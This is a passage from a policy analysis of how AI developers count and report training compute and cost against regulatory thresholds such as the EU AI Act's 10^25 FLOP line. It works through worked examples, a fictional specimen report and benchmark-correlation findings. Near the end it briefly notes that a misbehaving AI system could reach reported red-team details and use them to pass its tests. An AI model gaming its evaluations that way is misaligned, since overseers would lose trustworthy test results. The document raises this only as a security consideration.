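With 29 million GPU-hours, the result is about 37%. This is slightly below the published range of 38–43%, as expected, because the published figures cover only the time the chips were training, while the records also include interruptions.

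Suppose instead that the records totalled 40 million GPU-hours. Implied utilisation would fall to 27%, and the interruptions Meta described could not explain the difference. At the speed of the main run, the extra 11 million GPU-hours would have allowed more than 10^25 operations, enough to take another model past the EU threshold. The auditor would want to know whether the chips had been idle or training something else, or whether Meta had restarted part of the run and discarded the results. A total well below 24 million would be just as odd, and would suggest that some of the work took place on a cluster missing from the records or that the model was trained on fewer tokens than Meta reported.

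Long inputs leave some uncertainty in the total even if every published figure is correct. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% to the compute at 8,192 tokens per input but as much as 67% at 131,072. Meta kept the longest inputs for the end of pretraining because of this extra compute, and used about 800 billion tokens for the long-context stage. It is unclear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include them. If they do, the total could be as high as 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 7% above the short formula's result. If they don't, it could reach 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 13% above. Both differences exceed the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum would let a developer ignore, but are well within the EU's margin.

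### What the 30% margin allows

The 30% margin that the European Commission allows is a percentage of the reported estimate, not of the true total. If a developer estimates 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin is 0.24 × 10^25, so the true total could be from 0.56 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper end exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

| Reported estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Range of true totals | Position relative to the threshold |
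|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 to 0.91 | Below |
| 0.8 | 0.56 to 1.04 | Uncertain |
| 1.2 | 0.84 to 1.56 | Uncertain |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.95 | Above |

If an estimate is between about 0.77 and 1.43 times the threshold, the true value could be above or below the threshold. The Commission doesn't tell developers to add the margin of error before comparing their estimate with the threshold, so a developer with an estimate of 0.8 times the threshold does not have to notify the Commission at that point, while one with an estimate of 1.2 times the threshold does.

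The margin mainly protects developers who made a reasonable estimate with the information available at the time. It does not raise the legal threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Developers should make their first estimate before the large pretraining run begins, and those whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring their actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. If better records later show a total of 1.04 × 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the threshold.

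In return for this flexibility, the Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, their method and the uncertainty in the result. This documentation matters more than the size of the margin. If true utilisation was 50%, assuming 40% would cut a total of 10^25 to 0.8 × 10^25, which is still within the margin. An outsider could learn very little from that figure alone. With the GPU-hours, the peak speed and the source of the utilisation figure, they could see whether the developer had measured utilisation or picked a convenient value.

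A developer that notifies the Commission must report its estimate to two significant figures and describe how it reached the number. Two figures are more precise than a 30% margin supports. A developer whose estimate stays below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, which may therefore never learn through notifications of the cases where the assumptions matter most.

A 30% margin seems reasonable for a forecast but is generous for a finished run, since by then the developer knows from its logs exactly how many tokens the model processed. The Commission could have asked for a tighter estimate after training but chose the same margin for both.

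### Queries bought from another company

Developers often pay to use another company's model, for example to generate training data or grade answers. They know what they paid but usually not how large the model is or which chips it runs on. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would let developers estimate the compute from whatever they know about the system and from the market price of computing power. Casper, Bailey and Schreier compare this to fair-value accounting, in which a company estimates the value of an asset that has no exact price.

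Suppose a developer pays $2 million for a trillion tokens of output. One way to estimate the compute used to generate them is to start with the price. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's cost of serving its models was about 60% of its revenue in 2025. If the same share applied here, the seller would have spent $1.2 million on computing. At $1.80 per GPU-hour, the optimistic H100 price that Heim and Koessler used, that would pay for about 670,000 GPU-hours. At 30% utilisation, the chips would perform about 7 × 10^23 operations.

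The other approach starts with the number of tokens. If the developer guesses that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, then two operations per parameter for each of a trillion tokens gives 2 × 10^23 operations. The first estimate is more than three times the second, and neither is obviously wrong. The seller may charge a higher margin than Anthropic did, or the model may be larger than the developer guessed.

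An error of this size often won't matter much, because the EU margin applies to the overall total. If purchased queries make up 2% of a project's compute, even tripling their share adds only four percentage points. But the error matters a great deal when a developer generates most of its training data with someone else's model. Ideally, sellers would disclose the number of operations each query takes, perhaps as an average, but this could reveal the size of their models, which many keep secret.

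### What a training run costs

Cost figures vary even more than compute figures because people define "cost" differently. Someone who rents chips can multiply GPU-hours by the hourly price. A company that owns its chips can spread the purchase price over their working life, which accountants call amortisation, and charge each project for the hours it used. It can instead count everything it spent on the project, including failed experiments, data and staff.

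The table applies several of these methods to a run of 29 million GPU-hours on 16,384 chips, roughly what Llama 3.1 405B needed. The rental price comes from Heim and Koessler. The purchase price of $40,000 per chip, including a share of the servers and network, is invented.

| Method | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | $1.80 per GPU-hour | $52 million |
| Amortised over four years | Chips in constant use | $33 million |
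| Amortised over two years | Chips in constant use | $66 million |
| Outright purchase | The run bears the full price of the chips | $655 million |

None of these figures includes salaries, data or experiments. The amortised figures also leave out electricity and the data centre, which a rental price normally covers. A company could halve its amortised cost by assuming that its chips will last four years instead of two. Either assumption might be reasonable, because new chips arrive so often.

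*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* excludes hardware purchases from its definition of development. That sensibly rules out the last row of the table, since the chips will also train other models. But a developer that owns its chips could read the definition as excluding amortisation too and report little more than its electricity bill, while a competitor that rents would report the full $52 million. SB 1047's market-price rule would have avoided this.

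Published estimates can also depend on unstated assumptions about speed. Heim and Koessler's figure of about $7 million for 10^25 operations is right at $1.80 an hour per H100 only if each chip averages about 700 trillion operations per second. At the 400 trillion that Meta achieved on its largest cluster, the same run would cost about $12.5 million. Chips run faster with less precise arithmetic, so the $7 million figure could be right, but it assumes a much more efficient run than Meta's.

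### DeepSeek-V3's $6 million

The best-known cost figure in AI is probably the $6 million widely quoted for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. At $1.80 an hour, this sum would rent H100-class chips for about 3.3 million chip-hours. At Meta's speed, the chips would perform about 4.8 × 10^24 operations in that time, a little less than half the EU threshold. So $6 million is a believable price for one efficient training run, but it should not be taken as the price of creating the model from scratch.

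Casper, Bailey and Schreier use the $6 million figure as their main example of narrow accounting. DeepSeek trained V3 partly by distillation from a stronger model of its own, DeepSeek-R1, and the figure excludes the compute used to train R1. They point out that this makes the whole project look far cheaper than it was. The EU rules on compute allow the same omission.

Spending at similar companies suggests that a single training run can be a small part of a developer's compute spending. Epoch AI used stock-market filings to break down the expenses of two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in six months. A $6 million run would be about 4% of MiniMax's total and 3% of Z.ai's, with the rest going to other models, experiments and failed attempts. DeepSeek's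 spending may have been quite different.

The $6 million figure is still useful for comparing the efficiency of final runs, if the figures compared cover the same stages and use the same hourly price. It is a poor guide to what a new competitor would need to spend, or to whether a developer is small enough to be exempt from regulation.

### What company filings show

Publicly listed companies have to publish detailed accounts, and several AI developers have now done so, including MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in January 2026. Epoch AI compared these two companies' spending with an estimate for Anthropic, which it took from press reports and describes as somewhat speculative.

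| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | Not separated | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 2,900, including staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Computing for research and development was the largest expense at all three companies, making up 42% of the total at Anthropic, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai. At the two companies with separate figures for staff, it was 2.5 to 3 times the staff costs. Rules that exclude labour, such as SB 1047 and the 2025 principles, therefore still cover the larger expense.

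Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini reports that $5.6 billion of this was in the second quarter. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You found that the next quarter's figure was close to $10 billion. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

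These numbers give outsiders a better idea of the company's size than they had before, and they support Epoch AI's earlier estimate. If Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, as the table implies, it spent about $4.5 billion of that in the second half. That is consistent with spending rising from $2.3 billion in the first half to $8.9 billion in early 2026.

The expense line is much less useful for a law that applies to individual models. It combines compute and infrastructure, so the figure alone can't show how much was spent on training, let alone on any one model. Converting the money into operations would be little better than guesswork, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip from competing suppliers and the price it pays may depend on deals that last for years. From around the end of September 2026, it also began committing to leases for its own data centres, with $125.2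 billion of rent over five years. As the company moves from cloud services to leased equipment, its reported costs could change even if the amount of computation stays the same.

Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. But false statements to investors can bring serious penalties, so a company has a strong reason to get the total right. A regulator could therefore use that total for the kind of check that Brundage and colleagues described, and ask about computing missing from the reports on individual models.

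### Separate thresholds for cost and compute

Casper, Bailey and Schreier recommend that laws set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and that crossing either should be enough to trigger the legal duties. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both, which makes a law easier to avoid. For example, suppose the thresholds are 10^26 operations and $100 million. One hypothetical project uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations and costs $80 million, and another uses 5 × 10^25 operations and costs $300 million. SB 1047's approach would cover neither project, while separate thresholds would cover both.

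Their main argument is that developers can substitute money for compute or compute for money, so two thresholds are harder to avoid than one. Text generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute, while text written by experts is expensive and uses none. A developer close to the limit could therefore buy more human-written data if a law counted only operations, or generate the data if it counted only money.

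One measure can also be useful when the other is uncertain. In the earlier example of purchased queries, two reasonable methods gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of more than three, but the invoice was for exactly $2 million. In the Llama example, the compute was known to within about 13%, while the cost could be anywhere between $33 million and $655 million.

The argument has a weakness in how it treats labour. Casper, Bailey and Schreier exclude human labour from development, yet their best example of an expensive, low-compute project depends on people writing data. If a standard counted data bought from a contractor but not the salaries of the developer's own employees, the developer could lower its reported total by hiring the writers directly. To prevent this, the standard would have to count the cost of producing data regardless of who employs the people producing it.

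SB 1047's cost test had a different limitation. It priced only computing operations, leaving out data and purchased services. It added only the price of computing to what the compute threshold already measured, so it would not have caught a developer that replaced compute with human work.

A cost threshold would also bring some expensive but unremarkable models under the law. Developers would have to keep a second set of records, though these largely exist already because every company tracks its spending. The bigger problem is that lawmakers would need to specify in detail how to calculate cost. Without a fixed rule for pricing owned chips, for example, a developer could choose whichever row of the earlier table suited it.

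Falling prices strengthen the case for keeping the two thresholds separate. At Meta's speed and $1.80 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million, above SB 1047's $100 million threshold. If that price halved, the same run would cost about $62 million and SB 1047 would no longer cover it, although the model would be just as capable. With separate thresholds, the developer would still exceed the one for compute.

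## What a developer's accounting report contains

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests six items that regulators could require in an accounting report for each distinct activity in data curation, pretraining, fine-tuning or testing.

Researchers already account for compute on a smaller scale. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gives authors a checklist, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reproduces. Under the checklist, authors should state the compute for each experimental run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project used more than the paper reports. The last disclosure matters because the published experiments can leave out about a third of a project's computing. Those in *LinMix* (2026), a paper on mixing training data from different sources, took about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the researchers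 estimate that the whole project took about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs.

### Six items for each activity

The first item is a clear description of the activity and its purpose. A reviewer needs this to decide which counting rule applies and whether one row combines several activities. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, reports that post-training took about nine days, in which the developers ran each stage several times with different settings. A single row labelled "post-training" would mix the runs that produced the final model with discarded runs, and a reviewer could not separate them.

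The developer then explains whether and how the activity relied on open resources. A useful explanation names each resource, its publisher and its release date, so that a reviewer can find it. Without those details, a company could publish its own teacher model and leave it out of the count because it is an open resource, without disclosing that it trained the model. The explanation also helps a reviewer understand surprising results, such as a small training run that produces a very capable model because the developer started from someone else's weights.

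The third item is whether the developer undertook the activity solely to reduce risk. A reviewer can then see how much compute the developer excluded for this reason and check the claim against the description of the work. If the report omitted this item, a reviewer would see only the smaller total and wouldn't know there was an exclusion to question.

Estimates need explanation because a guess and a measurement look the same in a table. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on another language model, found that utilisation during post-training stayed well below 10%, partly because the model spends much of that time generating text. A developer that assumed 40% for this stage would report more than four times the actual number of operations. Reviewers can catch the mistake only if the developer labels the 40% as an assumption and explains where it came from.

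The fifth item, the calculation, lets a reviewer repeat the arithmetic. Training EngGPT2 took about 250,000 GPU-hours, including about 2,000 for a phase on long inputs. That phase lasted about 20 hours and used up to 512 GPUs. Running all 512 throughout would have taken about 10,000 GPU-hours. The phase may have used far fewer GPUs for most of the time, or the 2,000 figure may be wrong, but a reader who saw only the total of 250,000 could not have noticed the discrepancy.

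The calculation behind a price also shows what the price covers. *Olmo 3* puts the model's cost at $2.75 million, the price of 1,024 H100 chips for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour. For about the first nine and a half days, pretraining used only 512 of them. The figure therefore covers all the chips the team had reserved, whether or not training was using them. Leaving out the other 512 chips for that period would reduce the cost by about $230,000.

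The last item is the activity's final compute and cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found very few models whose developers had reported both computing resources and total cost. One was BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, which cost $3 million including experiments. The paper estimated the cost of the final run at $1.99 million, based on the run's GPU-hours and cloud prices. The gap is unsurprising, since the final run used only about 37% of the project's energy. But without a cost for each activity, nobody outside the project can tell how much of the $3 million paid for that run.

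### A specimen report

The table below is a report that the hypothetical company with the in-house teacher might file under the EU counting rules. The company uses Nvidia H100 chips, again with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and prices them at $2 an hour each, as *Olmo 3* does.

The company uses a utilisation rate of 40% for training runs, 30% for generating synthetic data, and 10% for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and red-teaming. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on combining benchmark scores, treats 40% as typical for dense models. The project and its margins of error are fictional.

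| Activity | GPU-hours (millions) | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Cost ($ millions) | Method and utilisation | Margin | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student pretraining | 4.21 | 6.0 | 8.42 | Model size and tokens; 40% | ±5% | Counted | E1: token and chip logs |
| Private synthetic data | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.88 | Model size and tokens; 30% | ±30% | Counted | E2: generation logs, with discarded samples |
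| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.81 | 1.0 | 5.62 | Chips and time; 10% | ±30% | Counted | E3: chip logs and speed tests |
| **Counted total** | **7.96** | **8.0** | **15.92** | | **±11%** | | |
| In-house teacher | 28.09 | 40.0 | 56.18 | Model size and tokens; 40% | ±5% | Excluded: parent model in distillation | E4: token and chip logs |
| Discarded branches | 3.51 | 5.0 | 7.02 | Chips and time; 40% | ±20% | Excluded: only taught the staff something | E5: list of runs, reasons for stopping |
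| Reward models | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.42 | Chips and time; 40% | ±20% | Excluded: auxiliary models | E6: chip logs |
| Red-teaming | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.56 | Chips and time; 10% | ±50% | Excluded: purely diagnostic | E7: test plan and chip logs |
| **Excluded total** | **32.09** | **45.4** | **64.18** | | **±7%** | | |
| **Total with nothing excluded** | **40.05** | **53.4** | **80.10** | | **±8%** | | |

A reviewer can check any row by multiplying its GPU-hours by 3,600, the peak speed and the utilisation. For student pretraining:

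4.21 × 10^6 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The student has 100 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, so the short formula, 6PD, gives the same result. A teacher with 400 billion parameters generated 1.25 trillion tokens of synthetic data, including the tokens the company threw away. At two operations per parameter for each token, this took 1.0 × 10^24 operations.

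Listing the activities separately makes the report useful to people who disagree about which ones to count. Someone who prefers Casper, Bailey and Schreier's principles can add the teacher, the discarded branches and the reward models to the company's total of 8.0 × 10^24 and get 53.3 × 10^24. They couldn't calculate that figure from the company's total alone.

Separate margins also show that the student is under the threshold, which the EU's blanket 30% margin on the total of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP would leave uncertain. Most of the counted compute in the specimen comes from pretraining, which the company can measure well. Even if all three counted rows were wrong in the same direction by their full margins, the total would be between 7.1 and 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

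This result depends on stating utilisation for each row. If the company had assumed 40% utilisation for all three counted activities, it would have reported about 11.3 × 10^24 FLOP and notified the Commission unnecessarily. The cost column would not have revealed the error, because cost depends on how long the chips ran, regardless of utilisation. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used a sixth as many operations as pretraining but cost two-thirds as much.

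The costs cover only computing. A project that bought text from expert writers would need another row, with a cost but no operations.

A report can be internally consistent and still be incomplete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing regulatory regimes it covers has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute or to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Itemising activities helps a little, because they depend on each other. If the company deleted the teacher model's row, the synthetic-data row would still refer to a 400-billion-parameter model, and a reviewer could ask who had trained it.

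### The EU's existing documents

The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training, though in much less detail. The AI Act's *Annex XI* covers the computational resources used for training (such as the number of operations), training time, "other relevant details" and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers can record this on the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025).

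Some figures on the form are more precise for the AI Office than for national authorities. The AI Office would see training compute to at least two significant figures, while national authorities would see only the order of magnitude. For training time, the AI Office would see the number of days and the number of chip-days for each type of chip, both to at least one significant figure, while national authorities would see a range, such as one to three months. Both would see the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, and a benchmark of the compute needed to run the model. Developers also describe how they measured or estimated each figure. If a cloud provider has not given them enough information to estimate the energy, they can enter "N/A" and explain what is missing.

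The table compares these documents with the six items.

| Item | Annex XI and the Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|
| Description and purpose | A general description of the training stages, with no compute for each |
| Open resources | Names of any earlier general-purpose models that the developer modified, and whether it used public datasets |
| Solely for risk reduction | Missing; developers of systemic-risk models describe their adversarial testing, but not its compute |
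| Estimates | Part of the description of the method |
| Calculation | One description for the whole total |
| Final compute and cost | One compute total; no cost |

For the specimen, the company could enter only 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It might instead enter about 7.0 × 10^24, because for models without systemic risk the European Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. The form does not specify which definition to use.

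The excluded 45.4 × 10^24 would not appear under either definition. The AI Office might still learn that the teacher model exists, because the form has a box for private synthetic data and a field for describing the models that generated it. But the form has no field for the teacher's compute.

The chip-days allow a rough check. The three counted activities used about 332,000 H100-days, which the company could round to 300,000. A reader who saw that figure would know only that the true number was between 250,000 and 350,000. At 40% utilisation, that range spans about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, more than half of the student's pretraining. Reporting two or three significant figures would be easy and would make the check much more useful.

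Developers don't have to send the form to anyone when they release a model, but they must give the AI Office the parts it requests. Each request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and expected developers to have drafted their documentation already. These duties also apply below the 10^25 threshold, so the AI Office could ask the company in the example for its figure even though the company never had to notify the Commission.

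The Act's wording for high-risk AI systems is broader than Annex XI's. AI Act Service Desk's *Annex 4* covers the computing resources used to "develop, train, test and validate" the system, which on a plain reading includes experiments and tests. Lawmakers could have used the same words for general-purpose models, but they limited the duty to resources used to train them.

The Act also lets the Commission prescribe how developers measure and calculate these figures, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable" (*Article 53.5*, myctrl.tools). In November 2024, an official told a Commission event that the method could go into secondary legislation once it was ready (Euronews, 2024). Progress has been slow. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for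 the year and ranked energy reporting lower. The Commission has since consulted companies on how to measure energy use (*EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, Digital Watch), but a common method would not make up for missing rows.

### What one report should cover, and when

A regulator has to decide whether each report covers a model, a family of related models or a whole developer. Casper, Bailey and Schreier note that developers often make several models from the same base, so applying every requirement to each could be redundant. They suggest that policymakers might regulate families or developers instead, but leave the details open. The European Commission requires documentation for each model and treats later versions from the same developer as the same model. One document would therefore cover the student and all its fine-tuned versions, but a second student with its own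 large pretraining run would need another.

Reporting by model seems the best choice for a threshold that applies to models, provided that each activity has a permanent reference number. The developer could then describe the teacher model once and cite it in each student model's report. A regulator could add up the compute behind one student, or behind the whole family without counting the teacher twice. A report on all of a developer's computing would instead be used to check whether the individual reports are complete.

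The rules also need a broad definition of "developer". Casper, Bailey and Schreier include separate legal entities that work together in a formal partnership. Otherwise one subsidiary could train the teacher model, another could train the student model, and neither would have to report the whole project.

The report has to change as training proceeds. Before training, it is a forecast based on the planned model size, data and chips. During training, the developer would update it when actual use departs from the plan or the total approaches a threshold. Afterwards, records replace the forecasts, and the margins of error should shrink. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, includes an explanation of any difference between the planned resources and those used. Keeping both figures in a training report would show whether a developer's forecasts tended to be too low, which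 matters if those forecasts decide when legal duties begin.

Developers may also keep training a model after releasing it. *Olmo 3* extended its best reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, and the result was released as Olmo 3.1. This added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the chip time reserved for the original. Under the Commission's approach, the extra training would call for an updated report on the same model.

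### The smallest item worth listing

A report could group minor activities, such as five-minute tests, into one row, up to a limit such as the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum allows for approximations. The limit should apply to their combined total, since otherwise a developer could avoid itemizing a large activity by splitting it into many small ones.

The 5% could be measured against the whole project or against the counted total. In the specimen, 5% of the whole project is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's counted total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP below the EU threshold, so a developer could hide enough compute in the "minor activities" row to stay below the threshold. 5% of the counted total is 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is exactly the compute for the reward models and red-teaming combined. That is a sensible amount to group together, and too little to affect the result.

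### Corrections and signatures

Developers will sometimes find mistakes. Suppose the company discovers that its teacher model generated another 3 trillion tokens, which the staff discarded and forgot. Generating those tokens took 2.4 × 10^24 operations, so the counted total rises to 10.4 × 10^24. The company now has two weeks to notify the Commission.

A corrected report should give the old figure, the new one, the reason for the change and the date when the developer found the error. If the developer could simply replace the old report, a regulator could not tell an honest mistake from a total the developer had known was wrong. Developers who sign the EU's Code already commit to updating their documentation and keeping earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The *Model Documentation Form* has a date and a version number, but no field for explaining what changed.

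It has no space for a signature either. The closest EU equivalent is in the Code's provisions on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These roles are for managing systemic risk, so they would not necessarily make anyone responsible for a calculation that puts a model below the threshold.

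A named officer's signature would be most useful in that case, because someone who has to sign has a reason to ask why 45.4 of the 53.4 units are missing from the total, before a regulator does. The signature can't make a number correct, and a senior manager will depend on engineers for nearly everything in the report.

### Full reports and public summaries

The regulator needs a fuller report than the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends giving regulators reports that are as complete as reasonably possible, with a technical annex, and publishing redacted summaries. It also recommends that developers present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions. In an accounting report, the equivalent would be to give both the developer's preferred total and the total under the least favourable reading of the rules.

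Competitors can infer more from some numbers together than separately. They can use operations and GPU-hours to work out utilisation, which shows how efficiently a company trains, and operations and model size to estimate the amount of training data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure for each category of information, and the same approach would work for accounting reports.

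A public summary of the specimen could give the counted total, the excluded total and the share excluded for each reason, without any GPU-hours, prices or model sizes. Readers would learn that the company had left out 85% of the project's compute, most of it for a teacher model. The company might object to revealing this, but a summary that didn't mention the teacher model would omit the main reason to doubt that 8.0 × 10^24 fairly describes the project.

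### Burden and security

Casper, Bailey and Schreier acknowledge that detailed accounting could burden developers and create security risks. The usual response to the concern about burden is that companies already have the records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that organisations track research and development spending for budgets and taxes, and calls separating computing from labour costs "straightforward accounting".

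That answer is only partly convincing, because a tax record can show what a company spent on computing without showing which jobs generated synthetic data and which belonged to a discarded branch. Staff need to label each job with that information when they start it. *LinMix* shows that researchers can do this for a modest project, since it gives separate GPU-hours for several model sizes and for each group of runs. A frontier company has far more jobs and people. Labelling jobs from the beginning should take little work, but reconstructing two years of experiments from old logs could take a great deal. Regulators can spare companies much of that work by publishing the template well before the first reports are due.

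Regulators also have to read the reports. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff as its enforcement powers took effect, too few to study thousands of pages from every developer. With a standard table, software could check the arithmetic and flag unusual rows for a person to examine.

The amount of detail can also depend on how much is at stake. If a developer accepts that its model is far above the threshold, a long defence of each exclusion does little to help a regulator classify the model. Explanations matter for the developer with a counted total of 8.0 × 10^24 and a much larger excluded total. This would place more of the burden on companies just below the threshold, some of them small, but those with few activities would have short reports.

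Security is a more serious objection. If a full report leaked, rivals and hostile governments would learn which methods a company had tried, how much it had invested in them and which ones it had abandoned. The AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential and protect it against cyberattacks, but a breach could still happen.

The specimen limits the damage by referring to logs, test plans and lists of experiments that stay with the company, where a reviewer can inspect them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also notes that a misbehaving AI system could gain access to reported information, and recommends considering this when deciding what to redact. Details of a red team's tests might help such a system pass them, but the number of GPU-hours the tests took probably would not.

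## Justifying an excluded activity

The third principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* says developers may leave out activities that they undertake only to reduce risks to society, provided that the work does not also make the model more capable. This exclusion depends partly on why the developer did the work, whereas most others depend on facts that a reviewer can look up, such as whether a dataset was already public or whether the chips repeated a calculation to save memory. Regulators could require a "rigorous, auditable justification" for leaving such work out.

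### The reason for the exclusion

Suppose a developer has used 0.97 × 10^25 operations on a model, and its safety team asks for another 0.05 × 10^25 to train the model to refuse criminal requests. The total would rise to 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. If all of it counted, the developer would have to pay for the extra chip time and also take on the legal duties for systemic-risk models. Some developers would drop the extra training. If the developer can exclude the 0.05 × 10^25 from the total, it has no legal reason to drop the training.

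Few developers will ever have a model whose legal status depends on an exclusion, because the total must be above the threshold by no more than the amount excluded. Here that means a total between 1.00 and 1.05 × 10^25. In the invented project with the in-house teacher, red-teaming took 0.1 × 10^24 operations, about 0.2% of all the compute the company used. Excluding that amount would change a model's status only if the total were between 1.00 and 1.01 × 10^25. The EU's 30% margin of error is far wider than either range.

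But the few developers who need the exclusion also have the strongest reason to apply it too broadly. A company at 1.02 × 10^25 can look back through its training stages for compute to classify as safety work, which would not help a company at 5 × 10^25.

### Why "only" is hard to prove

The principle has one condition about purpose and another about effect. Purpose is a weak test because most safety work has more than one purpose. For example, training a model to refuse criminal requests protects the public, but it also protects the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. If a commercial benefit disqualified an activity, hardly any would pass. The name of the team that did the work is no better a test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) observes that people often treat research as safety research by default because a safety team released it.

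Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. To find out whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests) measure anything beyond general ability, they collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

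| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
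| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the correlation between two capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%. Correlations with training compute alone were similar, at 79.8% for MT-Bench. A developer can therefore raise many safety scores just by training a larger model, so a better safety score is poor evidence that an activity improved only safety.

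Ren and colleagues measured correlations across different models, which can't show what one activity did to one model. For example, the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, followed accuracy almost exactly across chat models (95.5%). Yet they accept that it may work properly for comparing techniques on a single model, which is the comparison a developer needs to justify an exclusion.

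Later studies give more reason to be careful about which test a developer picks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

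The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and judges whether each record is unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge's headline score correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly identifies as harmless, correlated at only 0.16. When Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, the correlation for specificity was 0.85. A developer that could choose the scoring rule and the comparison models after seeing the results could therefore argue either that the benchmark tracks general capability or that it doesn't.

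### A parallel in tax law

The United States gives companies a tax credit for research, which tempts them to describe ordinary production as research. A developer might similarly describe ordinary training as safety work to avoid regulation. American courts have spent decades testing claims for the research credit.

In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the main rules. A company has the burden of proof and must keep records detailed enough to show that its spending qualifies. At least 80% of its research activities on a product must belong to a process of experimentation, in which it evaluates possible solutions to a real technical uncertainty. A court may accept an estimate of the amount spent, but only after the company proves that qualifying research took place.

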